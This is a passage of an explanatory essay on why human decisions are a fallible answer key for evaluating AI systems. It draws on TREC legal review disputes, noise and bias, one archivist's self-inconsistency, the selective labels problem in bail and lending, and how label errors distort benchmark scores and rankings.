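Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for Autonomy, a company in the document-review business, recommended that computers sort the clear documents while people concentrate on the ambiguous ones. They also accepted that an expert who knows the case can provide a gold standard for a small number of documents. This is close to what the topic authorities did, so Barnett and Godjevac's position is closer to Grossman and Cormack's than it first seems.

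In *The False Dichotomy of Relevance* (2011), Nelson, a lawyer, imagines a calendar entry that mentions a product and the date of a meeting about it. Nelson asks whether the entry is relevant to a request for documents about plans for that product, and whether the answer changes if it also lists the attendees or the agenda. Nelson doubts that any rule could settle all such cases and believes that a large share of documents in most lawsuits are similarly hard to classify, but gives no count.

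Nelson proposes ignoring marginal documents and counting only "clear misses". Like Grossman and Cormack's method, this requires that people can tell a clear miss from a marginal document. Their disagreement is about how many documents are marginal. Information scientists also disagreed about the cause of inconsistent judgements. According to the e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), Webber, Chandar and Carterette concluded that relevance judgements are inherently fuzzy, and that human error explains only part of the inconsistency.

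The TREC documents are good evidence that plain mistakes cause a large part of the disagreement between reviewers. The 90% figure is much less certain, because it depends on two judges with a stake in the result, a favourable sample and guidelines that settled many questions in advance.

### What this means for comparing people with software

The answer matters because Grossman and Cormack used the same answer key in 2011 to compare the human reviewers with two of the teams that had used software, Cormack's at Waterloo and one from a company called H5. People still did much of the work in these teams, and at Waterloo someone had looked at every document the team handed over. But on average the teams' staff read only 1.9% of the collection for each request.

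| Average over five requests | Software-assisted teams | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |

Chance could explain the difference in recall but not the difference in precision. The figures for human reviewers are estimates for the whole collection, based on the sample they coded. The teams did not do better than the human reviewers on every request, as there was no meaningful difference between Waterloo and the reviewers on the football request.

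Only the human reviewers' codings could be appealed, and the teams under test chose which ones. Waterloo handled four of the five requests, and Grossman was the final judge on the fifth. Grossman and Cormack argue that the procedure, if anything, favoured the human reviewers, because any reviewer's mistake that nobody appealed stayed in the answer key as correct. This is true of mistakes the teams overlooked, but it doesn't address the possibility that the topic authorities' opinions were closer to those of the teams, which had been able to consult them about what counted as relevant. The reviewers had only the written guidelines, though Grossman and Cormack say these were more detailed than the guidance the teams received.

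If most of the overturned codings were differences of opinion, the comparison would mainly show that the teams understood the topic authorities better, but if most were plain mistakes, it shows that the teams searched better. The 53-point gap in precision is too large for a few arguable documents to explain, so the teams probably did search more precisely.

### Disputes without a clear answer

Even careful review can't settle some disagreements, often because the rule is too vague. The guidelines for the football request excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a particular player, team or game. One email joked that a colleague probably watched "that manly Monday night Football", and it is unclear whether that refers to a particular game. As with the disputed mathematical proofs, only a clearer rule would settle the question.

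In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe what they do when their experts keep disagreeing about the same standard. They take this as a sign that the definition is ambiguous or that the rating scale divides cases in the wrong places, and they rewrite the standard. They work mainly at Forum AI, a company that turns expert judgements into automated evaluations of AI systems.

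In other disputes the rule is clear but the evidence is missing. *Peerify* has two sets of labels for the same 800 claims, one based on the paper under review and the other on the discussion between its authors and the reviewers. The paper alone left 359 claims "not determined", compared with 84 for the discussion, so a claim that seems undecidable may just need a different source. But a new source can also change the other answers, and the two sets of labels matched on only 175 claims.

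More evidence may not resolve disagreements about borderline cases. *Peerify* also compares automated labels with the consensus of two people on 300 claims. The automated label differed from the consensus on 29 claims. In 20 of these, one label was "partially supported" and the other was either "supported" or "not supported". In only three, one was "supported" and the other "not supported". Without the middle label, some of the 20 smaller differences could have become complete contradictions.

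Sometimes both answers are wrong, as they were in about one in ten of the *Peerify* disputes. A reviewer who had to pick one of the two labels would have given a model credit for a wrong answer in each of those cases.

Finally, people may agree on the facts and the rule but weigh things differently. Goldfarb and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism". They refer such cases to a larger group of experts, and if that group can't agree, they take a majority vote. This is practical because they need a label to calibrate an automated judge. But a vote of six to five produces the same label as a unanimous one, so a model that gives the minority's answer is marked wrong even though nearly half the experts agree with it.

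### How uncertain answers can hide expertise

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that split votes can also make a weak model look like an expert. Suppose five radiologists read an X-ray and three of them see a problem. The majority answer is "yes", but another equally skilled radiologist has only about a 60% chance of giving it, while someone who guesses has a 50% chance. Over 100 such X-rays, the skilled radiologist's chance of matching the majority at least 80 times is about 1 in 60,000. If nine out of ten radiologists agreed on each X-ray, that chance would be 99%. A test full of split decisions therefore gives experts low scores and barely separates them from people who guess.

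They checked this on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority answer of five radiologists as the reference standard. Three other radiologists and several AI models read the same X-rays. The table shows how often they were right about whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker.

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Three other radiologists (average) | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
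| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

On the X-rays that split the five radiologists three to two, Gemini 3 was only 5 points behind the other radiologists, but on the unanimous ones it was 26 points behind. An evaluator who tested only the split cases would have missed most of the difference in skill. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. They also warn that an adjudicator's decision on a disagreement between two doctors is just one more expert opinion, which a different adjudicator might reverse.

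They assume that the right answer is whatever the majority thinks, and they limit their argument to questions where people set the standard that way. The limit matters because a majority can be wrong, as most players were about three of the Tall T's, which a ruler would have shown. If a better scan could settle the X-rays that radiologists disagree on, those X-rays would be among the best cases for identifying experts, since even a mediocre radiologist can get the easy ones right. Leaving out the disputed X-rays would also deny credit to a model that beats radiologists on hard cases. So an evaluator should look for independent evidence before deciding that a split vote means the answer is uncertain.

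### Recording the outcome

A reviewer should record why the answers differed as well as which one prevailed, because the reason for the disagreement determines what the evaluator should do with the case.

| Why the answers differ | What to record | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| One side made a mistake | The evidence and the rule that show it | A win for the other side |
| Both sides made mistakes | The correct answer | An error for both |
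| The rule is vague | Each reading of the rule | Undecided until someone clarifies the rule |
| Evidence is missing | What would settle the case | Undecided |
| The case is borderline | Its place on a graded scale | Undecided, or partial credit |
| Experts weigh values differently | How many experts take each side | A win for neither |

The reviewer should decide whether a disagreement is an error or a difference of opinion before learning which answer came from the model. Otherwise, a reviewer who favours one side could easily call a case arguable to keep that side from losing it. The review form also needs an option for arguable cases. The topic authorities at TREC could rule only "responsive" or "non-responsive", so the answer key doesn't show which of their rulings were arguable.

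Forcing a verdict on every case can reverse the result. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 220 cases. The model is right in 90, the person is right in 30, and the other 100 depend on values. If the reviewer must pick a winner each time, one who shares the person's values would decide all 100 for the person, giving the person a 130 to 90 win. A reviewer who shares the model's apparent preferences would give the model a 190 to 30 win. Tossing a coin for each of the 100 would on average preserve the model's lead of 60 cases, but the added noise would reduce McNemar's statistic from 30 to about 16. The evaluator should instead report 90 to 30, with 100 undecided.

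## The argument that human decision-makers are not a gold standard

Even when a disputed question has a right answer, an evaluator could skip the review and assume that the human gave it. That would be sensible if human decisions were a gold standard. The argument that they are not has four steps:

1. Competent people decide the same case differently.
2. The same person decides the same case differently at different times.
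3. People are often wrong when an independent answer is available to check them against.
4. A standard with these faults cannot by itself show that a system is wrong when it disagrees.

Steps 1 and 2 imply a minimum error rate. If two people give different answers to a yes/no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Pairs of the seven legal teams disagreed on an average of 25% of document families. If every family had a right answer, the teams were wrong on at least 12.5% of them on average. The error rate could have been much higher, because teams that agreed may both have been wrong.

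### Bias and noise

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish two kinds of error. Bias is the average error, as with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. Noise is scatter, as with a scale that gives a different weight each time the same person steps on it.

Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that noise is "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". "Unwanted" excludes differences that nobody minds, such as people's taste in films. Different diagnoses for the same patient are unwanted because at least one of the doctors is wrong. Disputes about values, which a reviewer should leave undecided, are therefore not necessarily noise.

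For numerical judgements, the two kinds of error combine in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose a garage's repair estimates are 5% too high on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 10%. The average squared error is 5² + 10² = 125. Removing the bias would reduce it to 100, while halving the noise would reduce it to 50. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman said that reducing either improves accuracy, but that nearly all the research had been about bias.

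strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* lists the book's three types of noise. Level noise is a difference in people's averages, such as one judge giving longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency, such as a radiologist reading the same mammogram differently on different days. Level noise explains very little of the disagreement between the two legal teams that called similar shares of the documents responsive.

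Professionals can differ widely in their judgements of the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same five invented customers. The premiums differed by a median of 55%, about five times as much as most people at the company had expected.

An evaluator can detect noise by asking for the same judgement twice, but repetition will not reveal a bias that everyone shares. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers that varied in how assertive they sounded. This skewed how many factual errors human annotators thought the answers contained. If confident wording affects most people in the same way, hiring more annotators will not correct for it.

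A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same file, so it has no noise, but it can still be badly biased. Language models can be biased and also noisy, because their answers often change from one run to the next.

### Different people

Written rules and skilled staff reduce disagreement but don't remove it. The two annotators who labelled 120 AI-agent episodes for Im answered three yes/no questions about each, and differed on 80 of the 360 answers, or 22%. They disagreed on at least one answer in 62 of the episodes. They found it comparatively hard to agree on whether the agent had complied with the policy, although both had the same policy document. Every difference was then resolved in a meeting, with a written justification for each, so the final labels probably make the cases look clearer than they were.

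In the 1990s, TREC, the conference behind the legal documents in the previous section, had additional assessors judge documents that an official assessor had already judged for 49 search topics. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) uses these judgements to estimate what would have happened if the additional assessors had reviewed the whole collection. On average, they would have found 57% of the documents that the official assessor considered relevant, and the official assessor would have accepted 69% of the documents they picked. Most of the assessors were former analysts at the US National Security Agency, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

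In these figures, the official assessors' answers count as correct only because TREC had made them official. If the additional assessors' answers counted as correct instead, the official assessors would have a recall of 69% and a precision of 57%.

### One archivist, three reviews

People who disagree with each other may each be applying a consistent view of their own, but that can't explain why someone would disagree with their own earlier answers. The second half of Cormack and Grossman's paper, subtitled "Roger and Me", is about such a person.

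Roger Christman, the senior state records archivist at the Library of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from former governor Tim Kaine's administration as part of his job, and the library published the emails he classed as open records. For each email, he first decided whether it fell under a legal hold, an order to preserve documents, concerning the shooting at Virginia Tech university. If it didn't, he decided whether it was an archival record and, if so, whether access to it had to be restricted.

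At least two years later, Christman reviewed 2,798 of the emails again without seeing his earlier answers, and contradicted himself on 901 of them. Over the next two months he read more than ten thousand emails from a different department, and then he reviewed those 901 a third time, again blind. Cormack and Grossman used his third answers to settle the disagreements between the first two.

The figure of 901 out of 2,798 emails, or 32%, overstates how often he contradicts himself across the whole collection. Instead of drawing a simple random sample, Cormack and Grossman took 200 emails from each of twelve groups, defined by the question and the type of disagreement, and added some more after finding a clerical error. Rare kinds of email therefore made up a much larger share of the sample than of the collection. The 901 also combines disagreements on three different questions. When Cormack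 and Grossman weighted the results to represent the whole collection, the rates for each question were lower.

| | Legal hold | Archival record | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails in the first review | 401,960 | 381,819 | 146,594 |
| Share on which his answer changed (estimate) | about 1% | about 21% | about 8% |
| Overlap: first and second reviews | 80.6% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| Overlap: software and first review | 79.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% |
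| Overlap: software and second review | 79.9% | 62.1% | 55.8% |

Overlap is the number of emails marked "yes" in both sets of answers, divided by the number marked "yes" in at least one. It is stricter than agreement because it leaves out the many emails that are obviously a "no". Only about one email in twenty fell under the legal hold, so a change of mind on 1% of all emails reduced the overlap to 80.6%.

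The last two rows compare Christman with software trained on his first answers to classify the emails. The software matched his second review slightly better than his own first review did on the archival question, but worse on restricted records. Overall, it disagreed with him about as much as he disagreed with himself, so counting all of that disagreement as software error would have been wrong.

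Some of his changes may not have been noise. In the third review he tended to side with whichever earlier answer was "no", and Cormack and Grossman suggest he may have become more careful or better informed. He also remarked that "this was a challenging review", which suggests that the 901 were mostly hard emails rather than random slips.

The study also can't detect his biases. If he gave the same answer twice, Cormack and Grossman accepted it as correct, so they never counted a mistake that he made every time. By this standard, his first review had a recall of 89% to 98% and a precision of 75% to 91%, depending on the question, but these figures probably overstate his accuracy.

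Cormack and Grossman also simulated a case review in which Christman's second answer settled any disagreement between his first answer and the software. Compared with his original review of all the emails, precision rose from 83% to 88% on average, and recall fell from 95% to 93%, a difference that could be due to chance. He would have read about 137,000 emails per question instead of 310,000. Christman was reviewing his own decisions, so the reviewer was no more expert than the original decision-maker.

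### Clinical and statistical prediction

Asking Christman again could not reveal mistakes he always makes. Finding those requires an answer from another source, such as what happened later. Psychologists have collected comparisons of this kind since the 1920s. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules better predict people's behaviour from the same information. Grove and Meehl describe the expert's method as informal and "in the head". The statistical method uses an equation, a graph or an actuarial table, which lists how often something happened to people of each type.

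The earliest study that Meehl found, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928, compared two prison psychiatrists' predictions about parole with a simple count of 21 factors, such as whether a prisoner had ever held a job. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that the psychiatrists were right for 85% and 80% of the prisoners they thought unlikely to violate parole, compared with 86% for the count. For prisoners they thought likely to violate it, the psychiatrists were right for 30% and 51%, compared with 51% for the count. The count matched or narrowly beat the better psychiatrist on each measure, but it gave a prediction for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

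Later researchers combined many such studies. Grove and colleagues (2000) found that mechanical rules were at least five percentage points more accurate than experts in 46% of 136 comparisons and about equally accurate in 48%. The experts were clearly better in less than 6%. Of the 48 comparisons in Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), 52% favoured statistical rules, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the experts. Rules were seldom less accurate than experts in either review, though these results don't show that rules are usually much more accurate.

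Recht argues that this follows almost automatically from scoring people on their average accuracy. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. If the score is the number of correct yes/no answers, the best prediction from the files is "will not reoffend" for everyone, which is right 70 times. An expert who picks 30 of them as likely reoffenders on an uninformative hunch would be right about 58 times, on 9 of the reoffenders and 49 of the others.

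The same reasoning works for probabilities. Let q be the share of a group who reoffend, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for a forecast p when a person does and does not reoffend. The best forecast is the p that gives the lowest value of

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best forecast depends only on the group's rate and the choice of penalty. With the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the best forecast is q, or 30% in this example. Someone who knows the right rate for every group will do at least as well on average as an expert with the same file. In practice the rates come from past cases, and Recht warns that they go out of date as the population changes.

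An expert can predict better than the table only by knowing something the file leaves out. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but now has a broken leg. The table still gives 90%, while anyone who has heard about the leg will put the chance close to zero. The example raises a serious objection to any comparison that gives people only the file, because a doctor at work can see that a patient looks ill, and a judge can watch how a defendant behaves in court.

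Meehl accepted that people sometimes notice a decisive fact that the model lacks, such as a broken leg, but proposed counting how often they are right when they call a case an exception. Case review suits this because the reviewer can record the reason for each departure from the model's answer, then check whether people were right in the disputes where they cited information the model lacked. Experiments that give both sides the same data can't test this, because they remove any extra information the expert might have had.

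Meehl also limited the claim to questions with a few possible answers and information that a machine can read. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, and he did not want to get rid of clinicians. As Recht notes, the limit to machine-readable information is now much weaker because language models can read medical records.

### Outcomes that the human decision hides

Bail decisions, like parole decisions, depend largely on predicting what someone would do if released. A US judge uses that prediction to decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to make that prediction and simulated using it to decide whom to release. In one simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had. Alternatively, it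 could jail up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime.

In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. This is evidence against the idea that judges were pursuing another goal that the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violent crime in particular or treating racial groups equally.

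Looking up who had been right was not enough to produce these results. When a judge released someone the algorithm would have jailed, court records show whether that person committed a crime, but when a judge jailed someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can know what that person would have done. This is the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is visible only when the human decided one way. Breast screening has a milder form of it, since a cancer that radiologists dismissed may still appear later.

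D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved an application that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the officer was right. But there was no such record for applications that the officer refused and the model would have approved, because no loan was made.

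For example, suppose an officer and a model disagree on 180 of 1,000 loan applications. The officer approved 80 of these, and 50 of the borrowers defaulted, so the model was right in 50 cases and the officer in 30. The officer refused the other 100, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Across all 180 cases, the model was right 120 more times than the officer if they would all have repaid, and 80 fewer times if they would all have defaulted. The model's accuracy on the 1,000 applications is therefore somewhere between 12 percentage points higher and 8 points lower than the officer's.

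A reviewer can't safely assume that a refused applicant would have had the same outcome as approved applicants with similar files. The officer may have refused that applicant for a good reason that nobody wrote down.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges get similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can have the algorithm pick 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. Every outcome they need is on record, because the algorithm jails only people whom the lenient judge released. This tests how well the algorithm chooses additional people to jail. To simulate the algorithm also releasing people whom every judge would have jailed, researchers still have to assume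 what those people would have done if released.

A randomised trial can establish more. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about trials in which the human decision-maker gets AI advice at random. In the loan example, two random groups of applicants of equal size would contain about the same number of people who would repay. If officers with AI advice approve 30 more of these people than officers without it, they must also refuse about 30 fewer, even though nobody can tell which refused applicants would have repaid. The unknown number of people who would repay cancels out when the groups are compared, as the 780 agreed cases do in the running example.

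An evaluator can use this to determine whether the AI's advice helps officers. For an AI that decides alone, the result is still only a range, which widens the more often the AI would approve people the officers refused.

The bail study is good evidence that judges make systematic mistakes about risk, though the exact size of the gain depends on the simulation. Judges are also inconsistent. According to Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and "the same judge treats cases differently from day to day".

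### Mistakes in copying facts

Predicting crime is difficult for anyone, so mistakes about bail might be weak evidence of how people perform on tasks where the answer is written on the page. Systematic reviews include many such tasks. Researchers write a search to find every study on a question, screen thousands of results for eligible studies, and copy out the data from each.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025, since revised) tested otto-SR, a workflow that uses language models to carry out systematic reviews. On 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR extracted 93.1% correctly and graduate-level human researchers extracted 79.7% correctly, so the humans made about three times as many mistakes. The answer key was based on data from the original published reviews, which adjudicators first corrected in a blinded review, so the original reviewers' mistakes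 were less likely to count against otto-SR.

The screening test had no such correction. On 32,357 search results from five reviews, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and the human researchers had 81.7%, with specificity at about 98% for both. The answer key was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full articles, so these scores measure how well otto-SR and the new researchers reproduced the decisions of earlier researchers. If otto-SR found an eligible study that the original reviewers had wrongly rejected, the study counted as a false alarm.

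Another part of the project suggests that people do miss many eligible studies. otto-SR repeated and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. Two people checked every discrepancy. The new data made results statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. Because the project also updated the reviews, some of the 50 additional studies may have been published after the original searches rather than missed.

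When Cao, who leads the project, presented it at a conference in May 2026, the abstract described its performance as "superhuman". A test against graduate-level researchers doesn't support so strong a conclusion. People in an experiment may have less experience, time or motivation than a team working on its own review, so a test can understate how well experts do at work. But this objection doesn't apply to the Cochrane authors, whose published reviews were their real work, or to Christman's first review or the bail judges.

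The comparison may also understate how well current AI performs. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, and much stronger models have since come out.

### What follows from a faulty standard

Step 4 of the argument says "by itself" because the meaning of a disagreement depends on how often each side is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. The share of disputes in which the model is right is then

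m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

| Human accuracy | Model accuracy | Disputes in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 85% | 90% | 61% |
| 85% | 85% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% | 29% |

If people are right 99.9% of the time, counting every disagreement as a model error does almost no harm. In the second row, which is the running example, the human was wrong in most of the disagreements. An evaluator who has only the two sets of answers can't tell which row applies, so they need evidence about the cases themselves.

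Bias and noise in the human answers also affect a system's score differently. Cormack and Grossman point out that when a system is very accurate, scoring it against human answers tends to measure how well it reproduces the flaws in those answers. No system can reproduce random errors, so noise lowers every system's score. But a system with the same bias as the humans can reproduce their biased answers and have them marked correct.

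The information scientist Ellen Voorhees argued in 2000 that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for search systems, because people agree with each other at about that level. The figure is better understood as a limit on what an evaluator can measure using one person's answers. A system could perform much better than that and still get a low score against those answers.

Asking several people can provide a better standard. In the interview about noise, Kahneman expected that pooling the judgements of 12 underwriters would help. Averaging 12 independent judgements divides the noise by the square root of 12. For the repair estimates, that would reduce the average squared error from 125 to about 33, of which 25 is bias that averaging cannot remove.

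Panels also help with yes/no questions. If three people are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority answer is right 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the model in the running example. So evidence against individual decision-makers is weaker evidence against panels. But a panel gains less when its members make the same errors, as the Tall T's players did.

A panel also takes much more work than reviewing only the disputes between one person and the model, which requires 220 judgements. For a panel, a second person would have to judge all 1,000 cases, and a third would have to judge the 255 or so on which the first two disagreed.

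Fallible people can still be the best standard available. No physical test or measurement can show whether an email is an archival record, so an evaluator has to rely on archivists. The evaluator can still report the resulting score as agreement rather than accuracy, as the FDA asks test manufacturers to do.

Human error doesn't mean the model is right, either. In the last row of the table, people are wrong in 15% of cases, but they are right in 71% of the cases where they disagree with the model. US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 variables to estimate a defendant's risk, for more than a million defendants. Yet according to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

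*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* reports a more even result. Its AI judges and human grader disagreed on whether a proof should pass in 121 of 1,000 cases. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of these blind, and agreed with the human on 22 and with the AI judges on 18. The sample contained too many proofs that only the AI judges had passed, and weighting it to match all 121 disputes raises the AI judges' share from 45% to about 48%. These disputes therefore give no reason to presume that either side was right.

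## How errors in the human answers distort a system's score

When human answers serve as the answer key, a system's score measures its agreement with people rather than its accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that many earlier benchmarks had confused the two. The gap between agreement and accuracy depends on how often people err and whether the system makes the same mistakes.

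### Independent errors

On a yes/no question, a model agrees with a person when both are right or both are wrong. Let a be the model's true accuracy and h the person's. If their errors are independent, then

score = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

In the running example, where a is 0.90 and h is 0.85, this gives 78%, as before. A perfect model would score 85%, because it would lose a mark for every mistake in the key.

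If a is a model's true accuracy and h is the accuracy of the human answers, the model's score differs from its true accuracy by (1 − h)(1 − 2a). The score is too low for any model that is right more than half the time, and the gap widens as the model improves. With h at 0.85, a 90% accurate model scores 12 points too low and a perfect one scores 15 points too low. Errors in the human answers also make models look more alike, since each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.7 points to the score. But as long as the errors are independent and people are usually right, the better model still gets the higher score on average.

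Errors in the answer key can narrow the measured gap between two systems, and in a small test, chance can hide the gap that remains. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* simulates two models that classify 100 texts. To make the answer key, two human coders, each right 80% of the time, label every text, and a third settles their disagreements. The models' true recall is 0.81 and 0.77, but both score 0.63 against this key.

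Label errors matter much less when the system is far less accurate than the human labellers. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished their turn, estimates that 97.1% of the dataset's labels are right. Its best model scores 86.1%. If the model's errors are independent of the labellers', its true accuracy is about 88%, so the bad labels lower its score by only about 2 points. The 97.1% estimate is rough because it comes from 197 clips judged by one listener, who got three of them wrong.

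### Overlapping errors

Now suppose that the person and the model are as accurate as before but tend to fail on the same cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 830 | 20 | 850 |
| Human wrong | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

They agree on 910 cases, so the model scores 91% instead of 78%, although it is still right on exactly 900. For any amount of overlap,

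score = 1 − model's error rate − human error rate + 2 × shared error rate

It follows that the score is too high whenever the model repeats more than half of the human mistakes. Here it repeats 80 out of 150, just over half, and the score is one point too high. Different amounts of overlap can put models in almost the opposite of their true order:

| Model | True accuracy | Human mistakes it repeats | Score |
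|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 of 150 | 85% |
| Independent errors | 90% | 15 of 150 | 78% |
| Overlapping errors | 90% | 80 of 150 | 91% |
| Exact copy of the human | 85% | 150 of 150 | 100% |

Shared errors also inflate sensitivity, as they did in the FDA's example. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a more extreme invented case in which the reference test finds only half of the patients and a new test finds 80%. If the tests miss patients independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%, because out of 100 patients the new test finds 48 of the 50 that the reference test finds, but only 32 of the 50 that the reference test misses.

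### Why models repeat human mistakes

A system's errors are likely to overlap with those in the answer key when the same people label the training data and write the key. *On the Effects of Low-Quality Training Data on Information Extraction* (2015), which used clinical reports labelled by two equally expert coders, explains that a system picks up its labeller's habits, so if the labeller marks too much text, the system will too. The system then gains points for this habit if the same labeller also marks the test set. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), researchers deliberately put the same systematic errors into the training and validation labels, and their models seemed to perform well even when 25% of the labels were wrong.

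A model doesn't copy random mistakes in its training labels, which partly cancel out over many examples. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that the best spam filters make fewer errors than the users whose labels they learned from.

Errors can also overlap without any shared training, since some items, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out, are harder than others.

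### Reversed rankings

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) found a clear reversal in a task where a system must decide which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses. They scored each system's answers to 4,861 such questions against three versions of the answer key. For "the past week", for example, the existing key had the sense of seven days starting on a Sunday, but three lexicographers independently chose any seven consecutive days.

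| System | Original key | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained on labelled text, led on the original answer key but was about 10 points behind on the latest one. The systems' answers never changed, so the keys must account for the whole difference. Between the last two keys, the marking of 190 of GPT-5.5's answers changed from wrong to right, and only 5 changed from right to wrong.

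The 2026 figures may favour GPT-5.5. The lexicographers reviewed only 363 labels, each of which had been disputed by at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants, so they could correct a label only where GPT-5.5 disagreed with it. But this doesn't explain the reversal, which had already appeared with the 2022 key, made before GPT-5.5 existed. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the researchers had chosen which labels to review, also gained 3.3 points from the last correction.

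Older systems probably owed part of their standing to errors they shared with the human answer key. Philippov and colleagues used newer language models to relabel a standard training corpus, then retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. The systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled.

A reversal on this scale may be unusual. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 vision models on images chosen because models often fail on them. Accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, and about half of its apparent errors were on images that had no correct label. But the ranking hardly changed, and about 95% of the pairs of models kept their order (Kendall's tau was 0.90).

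Label errors are most likely to change a ranking when the systems are much more accurate than the labels and close to one another in accuracy. Cormack and Kołcz consider two spam filters with true error rates of 0.5% and 1%, and labels that are wrong 6% of the time. Depending on how much each filter's errors overlap with the label errors, the better filter's measured error rate could be from 5.5% to 6.5% and the worse one's from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter could appear better. But when they ranked 17 real filters, replacing careful labels with ones from web users swapped only two pairs of adjacent filters.

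### The knee X-ray study

The choice of answer key can also affect whether AI seems to help people. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student judged all the images twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI classifier, in random order. In the AI session, students gave an answer, then saw the classifier's answer, its confidence and a heat map of the X-ray, and could change their answer.

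The 50 test X-rays came from a public repository, where 25 of the knees were labelled as having the disease and 25 as not having it. The researchers had trained the classifier on other images from the same source. They chose the test images so that the classifier would get only 35 right, missing eight cases and raising seven false alarms, because an almost perfect classifier would have given the students little reason to doubt it.

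One radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). They could not see the original labels, the classifier's or students' answers, or one another's grades. After discussing their disagreements, they gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1, which is too uncertain to count as healthy or diseased. They judged 21 of the other 27 diseased and 6 healthy. This contradicted the original labels on five images, all of which had been marked healthy.

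| Answer key | Images | Students alone | Students with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. The AI clearly helped when scored against the original labels, but the gain was half as large and could easily have been due to chance when scored against the panel's labels.

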